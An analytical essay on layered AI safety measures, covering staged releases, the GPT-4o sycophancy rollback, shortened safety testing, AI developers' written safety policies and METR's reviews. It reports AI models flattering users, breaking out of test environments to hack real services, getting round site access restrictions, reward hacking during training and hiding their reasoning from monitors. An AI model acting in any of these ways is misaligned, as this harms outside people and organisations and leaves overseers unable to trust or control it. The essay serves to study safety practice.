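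Starting with fewer people limits the harm a faulty update can do, but makes the fault easier to miss. Suppose an update has an unknown fault that harms one user in 10,000. If the company releases it to 500 million people at once, the update will harm about 50,000 of them. If the company starts with 5,000 people, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of them is harmed, in which case the company doesn't learn of the fault and goes ahead. The first stage would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one who is harmed, and the company would still have to find out about that harm.

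### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

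OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A stack of safeguards can lose its protection in much the same way, through changes that each pass a test on their own.

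OpenAI then checked the combined model in four main ways:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared questions, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
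| A/B test | How a small number of users rated and used the new version | They seemed to like it |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a vague unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

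Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and the A/B test over the experts. The good results were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because the new reward trained the model to produce answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test partly measured how highly users rated its answers. A flattering model would do well at both. The offline evaluations didn't measure flattery in enough depth to catch it. The spot checks were therefore the best chance of catching the problem, but the testers, like the engineers who worried about the cold before Challenger's launch, couldn't support their concern with numbers.

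If any one check can stop a launch, a faulty update has to get past all of them. OpenAI weighed the results together, so good scores could outweigh a warning. Letting every doubt stop a launch could block many updates that would have been fine, though OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel uneasy about such updates. But it could have spent a few more days looking for the cause of the testers' unease.

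The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI moved from a small test to all users in two days, which left little time to notice the problem while few people were exposed to it. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts, which it disclosed later that week.

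In the fuller account, OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Spot checks count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
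- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it would let a single warning stop a launch. It also depends on managers acting on a warning even when the measurements are good, which they declined to do in April.

### How long testing takes

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough testing with fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, while some recent tests lasted less than a week. It quotes a current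 tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports.

Automation may partly justify shorter testing, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks. But automated tests mainly find problems that someone already knows how to test for. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*, a critical commentary, mentions that some of GPT-4's threats took two months of testing to emerge. A one-week test would have missed them unless the testers already knew where to look. Similarly, the automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, but people who talked to the model noticed something wrong.

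However, the update gives only limited support to the case for longer testing. It changed the model's personality, whereas much of the concern about short tests involves dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon. More time also might not have helped, since the testers had raised their doubts before the launch.

Critics also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model from before it was finished. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The GPT-4o case weakens that reply, because a nearly identical model can behave quite differently in ways that matter. OpenAI had expected that update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards it concluded that no launch is really small.

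OpenAI could provide better evidence by continuing its tests after a release and publishing how many serious problems turned up only later. If the number stayed near zero, the shorter tests would be easy to defend.

### Staged release from GPT-2 to Mythos

The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it published only the smallest of four versions at first. It released the two mid-sized versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had begun to reproduce the model, so holding it back protected people less.

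The absence of known misuse was weak evidence, since the full version was not yet public. Publishing the weights was also irreversible, because anyone could keep a copy. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update only because it ran the model on its own computers. A company that publishes weights therefore has more reason to take each stage slowly.

OpenAI used waitlists to limit access to GPT-3 and DALL·E 2. It opened them to more people after improving its filters and monitoring, but did not say how much misuse these safeguards missed.

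In 2026, Anthropic followed a different pattern, giving the public and selected partners models with different safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it, and the White House then shut down the company's flagship models.

Outside users had access to an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's safety document, notes that Anthropic warned these users about deploying it unmonitored. In one test of coding agents, in which the testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. A model can behave better than its predecessor and still need a narrower release, because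 a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it needed evidence that the model's classifiers could replace a limit on who used it. Amazon researchers cast doubt on this when they got past the cybersecurity safeguards that month. Anthropic restored access once a new classifier reliably blocked their technique, but that result was weaker evidence about techniques nobody had tried yet.

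Claude Mythos 5, which is available to partners, runs without the cybersecurity safeguards that Fable 5 has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that some early access partners need reduced safeguards for defensive work. Restricting access therefore provides much of the protection that the classifiers provide for public use. At the end of August, these partners were already using Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still developing safety practices for them. That may be acceptable for a few carefully chosen organisations, but it would be a poor basis for adding many more.

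### Tests that harmed outsiders

Limiting the number of users doesn't protect people who never use the system. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet.

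The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests, and asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard.

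Anthropic and the evaluators had a good reason to switch off the model's cybersecurity safeguards in these tests, since a filter would hide what the model could do, but this made the other layers more important. Anthropic acknowledges that in the incidents it disclosed in July, it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards.

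Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It then added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must now commit to several further precautions:

- They run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
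- They tell the model not to access the internet, rather than that it has no access, because a false statement can lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.
- They check that each task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task may go looking for another way to finish it.

These measures mainly covered cybersecurity tests and high-risk training. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed problems outside those areas. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude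 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The suspension protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic. An agent that behaves well on copies of websites may behave differently on real ones, where pages change and submitting a form has real effects. If Anthropic later restores access because its evaluations have caused no more incidents, it will need to ask whether the models have improved or simply had no opportunity to cause one.

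### The pauses of August 2026 and the withheld models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI paused because of the July hack and because it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the pause.

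Before the hack, OpenAI concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every model that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Doubt therefore leads to a pause, which it did not with GPT-4o.

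OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing the model uses. This gives managers a permanent incentive to narrow the monitoring again once the hack seems distant, especially if nearly all the alerts turn out to be false.

Yicai's *OpenAI pauses frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. It also reports that some commenters suspected the pause was marketing or a convenient explanation for disappointing training runs, and asked how outsiders could verify the new safeguards. The cost of the pause and the specific rules make OpenAI's account more credible, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that the safeguards work.

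By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest models should never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some favoured keeping future leading models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell how widespread these views are.

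Keeping a model internal would make the first stage of a staged release permanent. It would stop the public from misusing the model, but it wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A company that never releases a model also can't learn from small groups of outside users.

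Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, more time for testing will help less than it used to, because a longer test of such a model may only produce more reassuring results.

### Whether layers return only after incidents

In many of the clearest cases, companies strengthened safeguards after a visible failure. Uber brought back its second employee after a death, OpenAI added sycophancy tests after users complained, and both OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their test environments after models hacked real systems. A company deciding whether to remove a layer could reasonably conclude that it won't restore the layer until something goes wrong.

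But Anthropic took some expensive precautions before its July disclosures. In February 2026 it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated those only once they were fixed. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

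Anthropic described these steps in its August post about the hacking incidents. Without the incidents, the public might have learned of the steps much later or not at all. Companies have to explain changes they make after a public failure, but at other times they can strengthen a safeguard without announcing it. They therefore probably restore layers without an incident more often than published cases suggest.

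The cases are also too few and too closely connected to settle the question. Several followed from the same hack in July, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for its own incidents. In most cases, the company added or widened safeguards rather than restoring one it had removed, so these cases are only indirect evidence about restoration. A proper estimate would also need to include incidents after which a company changed nothing, which companies have the least reason to publicise.

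## Written safety policies that hold the other layers in place

Developers often strengthen a safeguard only after something has gone wrong. A developer that publishes a safety framework commits in advance to the safeguards its models must have.

A written safety policy protects the other layers, though it isn't strictly a layer itself, because a document can't block a request or stop an agent. Without a policy, a manager who wants to drop a classifier only has to persuade colleagues that it catches little. If the company has publicly promised to keep the classifier, the manager must also get the company to break or rewrite the promise, and staff, customers and journalists may notice. The promise applies even when the classifier looks redundant, which is when someone is most likely to propose removing it.

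Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment on GovAI's research blog. The RSP seems to have affected what Anthropic built, since Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to develop input and output classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to investigate the reports and update its board every quarter.

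The main weakness of a written safety policy is that the company can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. Some laws now add conditions to such changes.

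### What changed in version 3.0

In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed itself not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the wording in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the two versions.

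| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short | A promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against theft by states | A company commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
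| Protections already in use | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, which safeguards they have, how much risk remains and why the company thinks it should go ahead. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

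The rewrite did not switch off any working safeguard. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. That gives reviewers a fixed baseline, which the company in the four-layer example lacked. Weakening the classifiers below the 2025 standard would break the promise, even if it happened through a series of changes that each looked minor.

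In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to describe how its safeguards have changed since the previous report and what this means for the overall risk. Because each report is compared only with the one before it, a reader could find every comparison reassuring and still miss a large change over two years. Anthropic also has to estimate the total remaining risk, but this would help only if the estimates are precise enough to show a gradual rise.

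Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with a mention of cyber operations as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. They suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### The argument that a lone pause is futile

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that pausing alone might leave the world less safe. The risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence policy.

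A company that removes a layer as redundant expects its other layers to prevent the harm. Anthropic was instead concerned that the harm might happen anyway, through someone else's model.

The two arguments have opposite structures. In the earlier example, both layers stop the same 95 of every 100 attacks. An attacker must get past both layers if one company has them, but if two companies with equally capable models have one each, the attacker can use whichever model is easier to misuse. The table shows how many attacks succeed in each case.

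| Layers in place | Both in one company | One in each of two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| One | 5 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 |

When rivals each remove a safeguard, the first removal does all the damage, whereas within one company the first is harmless and the second is disastrous. Only the second rival can truthfully say that its own decision made no difference. Anthropic withdrew its promise because of what competitors were likely to do, before any of them had forced it to. It acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

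Anthropic had a reasonable case for rewriting the policy early. If it had waited until a pause was due, it would have made the change just when it stood to gain most from it, and outsiders would have had more reason for distrust. But the argument that a lone pause is futile covers only part of the risk. A lone pause can't stop an attacker from using another company's model, but it prevents accidents with the model that the company would have built. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, and a pause at OpenAI could have prevented that whatever its rivals did.

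Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since weakened the futility argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices at one company spread because recruits and customers ask its competitors for them. He calls these effects "very strong" and thinks they work to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. If he is right, one company's promise to sacrifice something for safety could change what others do. A pause may still spread less easily than a classifier, because a rival that copies it has to give up much more.

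### Ambiguous thresholds and the incentive to deny them

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

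Williams and Freund point out that if crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. Removing these consequences might make the company more honest about the risk.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated research. In its log of policy updates, the company acknowledges that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for its stronger models. Version 3.0 then dropped the lower threshold, along with the commitment to write a safety case once a model crossed it.

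This episode supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, and there is no evidence that the incentive affected the decision. But a company could also deal with the incentive by keeping the penalty and letting an outsider, rather than the people it would affect, decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

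### Trust, precedent and GovAI's verdict

Some critics felt misled, because the old promise had sounded firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not correct that impression. People who relied on the old promise now have less reason to trust the new ones.

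Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return. They disliked the new version at first, mainly because Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They came to see it more favourably after studying it, because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They valued the new reports and the Roadmap, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

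Anthropic's promise to pause may have had value even if, as they plausibly suspect, the company would never have paused. The threat of a pause can make a company build safeguards early so that it never has to pause. Anthropic says something like this happened with its classifiers, which it built to meet a requirement for launching new models. The main loss from dropping the commitment may therefore be the safeguards that Anthropic would have built to avoid a pause.

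The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure. Anthropic has met some of the Roadmap's goals, including a fairly demanding one to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. This success could make the bug bounty look unnecessary, but matching the outsiders' findings overall doesn't mean finding the same jailbreaks. The current policy still includes bug bounties among the protections Anthropic will maintain.

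*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a limited pause in November 2026, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei still considers pausing development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow down. So a company can pause without having promised to, and perhaps without losing its influence. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and Amodei writes that the company only hopes to formalise its recent steps over time.

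### The smaller revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently in version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July. These revisions attracted less attention than version 3.0, but some affect when the policy's requirements apply.

The threshold for automated research has changed the most. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, it added that AI tools don't meet this test if they merely offset a slowdown with other causes.

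Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its earlier pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it. They would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed on that basis, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and progress would be no faster than before. The threshold would still be crossed if models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

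That definition is coherent, but it affects more than a forecast. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past this threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A narrower threshold can therefore postpone the review. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

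Other revisions are harder to classify as stronger or weaker. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. To meet it, a model previously had to give significant help to teams of moderate means, and the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace scarce world-class experts, which is a higher bar, but the weapon need only threaten harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

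Anthropic has both added and reduced oversight. Since version 3.2 of its safety policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Since version 3.4, Anthropic has to disclose every redaction in the public report, but that version also narrowed access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the full Risk Report. Anthropic now has to give it to at least 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly redacted copy. The company cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth as reasons. The policy still relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, so fewer people can now do this check.

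Some earlier revisions fit the pattern Vaughan found at NASA, in which an organisation reviews a departure from a standard and then changes the standard. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It said the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over good ones, which may well be true.

In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to address. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than by stealing the model, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. This is a redundancy argument in reverse, because it treats one layer as less important when another is easier to defeat.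 The argument holds only while jailbreaks remain the easier route, so Anthropic would need to reconsider the exclusion as its classifiers improve and theft becomes relatively more attractive.

Not all of the revisions weaken protection. But Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons mostly with the previous version, so readers who want to know how much the policy has changed since 2023 have to work it out themselves.

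### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk. One was persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Under this version, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" on any of the four risks after safeguards were added.

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the framework. It said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Unlike Anthropic's case for dropping the pause, OpenAI's argument treats the safeguard as redundant, so it depends on whether the other measures cover the same harm.

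Usage rules and investigations cover some of the risk from persuasion. A ban on campaigning stops a political consultant who follows the rules, and an investigation may catch one who doesn't. But these measures mostly take effect after a model is released. Under the old framework, OpenAI had to measure how persuasive a model was before release, and a worrying result could block it. OpenAI had replaced app review with monitoring in much the same way. It also had a separate reason to remove persuasion from the framework, which it had redesigned around severe harms it could measure. Persuasion may not fit that purpose well.

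Under the same update, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that adjusting won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework still affected OpenAI's decisions in August 2026, when early signs that a model might reach the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk contributed to the two-week training pause.

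### How matching clauses could spread a removal

A matching clause ties one company's safeguards to those of its competitors. OpenAI's clause allows the company to loosen its safeguards. Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the clause in the first version covered only an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer, while the second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

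Suppose three companies have clauses like this, and the first releases a dangerous model with no biology filter. The second concludes that attackers can already get help elsewhere and relaxes its own filter. The third can then make the same argument with more evidence, because it can point to both competitors. The first company's decision has weakened safeguards at all three, even though the other two followed their published policies.

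OpenAI's conditions would limit how far it could loosen its safeguards, because it has to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. But that limit still depends on the least careful company able to build such a model. The condition about overall risk is also easy to meet once one dangerous model is available, since another adds little risk. And a clause that permits loosening doesn't necessarily require a company to tighten its safeguards again if the competitor does.

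There seems to be no public case of a developer invoking such a clause. The closest is Anthropic's rewrite, which cited what competitors might do in general rather than a particular release. But companies can also match each other informally. According to Steven Adler, in OpenAI's early years a looser rule at another developer counted in favour of allowing a use. Informal matching would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the company wouldn't have to announce it.

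Matching can also strengthen safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies later added similar classifiers against biological weapons. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has clauses that work in this direction:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
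- If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two clauses require a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are less careful than others, neither clause would require a delay.

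### How much of today's safety comes from safeguards

A framework is useful only if the safeguards it protects work. In October 2026, METR examined whether they do when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines a layered argument. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and affects everything they do. If a model were misaligned only in certain contexts, safeguards such as monitoring would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe. They would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown, which is the more dangerous case.

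In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

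If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The Therac-20's software similarly looked safe because hardware interlocks were preventing the harm. Limited capability acts like another layer, but each stronger model weakens it without anyone having to propose its removal. A company that relaxed its monitoring because the overall risk was low could be depending on its models' limited capability, which its own research is meant to increase.

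The review was fairly brief, and METR relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that version would probably overrate this layer.

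METR had much greater access for its November work on automated research, but could publish less of what it found. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence instead of checking it themselves.

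## How to tell whether a layer can go, and who should decide

A company that never removed a safeguard would waste money and inconvenience its customers with layers that add no protection. Some extra layers even cause accidents. Companies therefore need a way to identify which layers they can remove, as well as a way to protect the rest.

### The case for removal

In 2018 the safety researchers Andrew Rae, David Provan and colleagues described "safety clutter" as the procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make work safer. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction sites by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises the earlier researchers' account of how clutter builds up. People duplicate checks, apply rules to staff who don't face the hazard, and turn simple precautions into elaborate procedures. Adding a safety task is easier than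 removing one, and people add tasks after accidents but rarely have an occasion to ask which ones are no longer needed.

Drift theories predict that safeguards decay and research on clutter predicts that they pile up, but both may happen in the same company. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. An AI developer could accumulate risk questionnaires that nobody reads while loosening the classifiers that block customers.

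The evidence that people find some safety work useless is better than the evidence that removing it is safe. For *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023), Halligan, Janes and Conner surveyed health-care staff in Britain and Australia, who often saw little value in paperwork, duplication and scheduled rounds to check on patients. But staff may not notice when a safeguard works. Users of the Therac-20 radiation machine, for example, thought its protective circuits were just a nuisance.

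The Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial on a water utility's construction sites. Researchers from Griffith University found that safety documents had little to do with keeping workers safe, and that removing clutter raised productivity. Rae and Provan also worked at Griffith, so the trial was not an independent test of their idea. The jobs were routine and repetitive, so crews could rely on habit. That is harder with AI systems that change every few months.

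Raheemy and colleagues separate safety work that is worthless from work that is useful in principle but badly designed or delivered. An approval prompt that appears 100 times a day may belong to the second group, and showing it only for risky actions could be better than removing it. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has shown that clutter causes serious injuries, and warn that clearing it too broadly could weaken real protection.

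### When an extra layer does harm

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about nuclear sites, that adding guards can make a site less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* lists his three reasons. An added component can introduce a fault that disables all the others, as when a new guard secretly works for the attackers. People may shirk because they expect someone else to do the job. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is childproof aspirin caps, which led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out.

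Sagan thinks this last effect helps explain the Challenger launch. Four senior managers at Thiokol first supported a delay, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring. The cold had stiffened both rings. Sagan's explanation is compatible with Vaughan's, since both effects could have been at work.

Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009) gives an example of a backup that adds danger. Suppose each engine on a plane fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Otherwise, the plane can fly on a single working engine. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. With two, it is 2.8 per cent: a 1.99 per cent chance that at least one explodes, plus a 0.81 per cent chance that both fail without exploding. With four, the engines almost never all fail, but the higher chance that at least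 one explodes raises the total to 3.9 per cent. Boeing used real failure rates in a similar argument for giving its 777 two engines.

AI safeguards can add danger too. If a monitor stores every user's conversations, they could be stolen, and a faulty classifier could take down a service that people need in an emergency.

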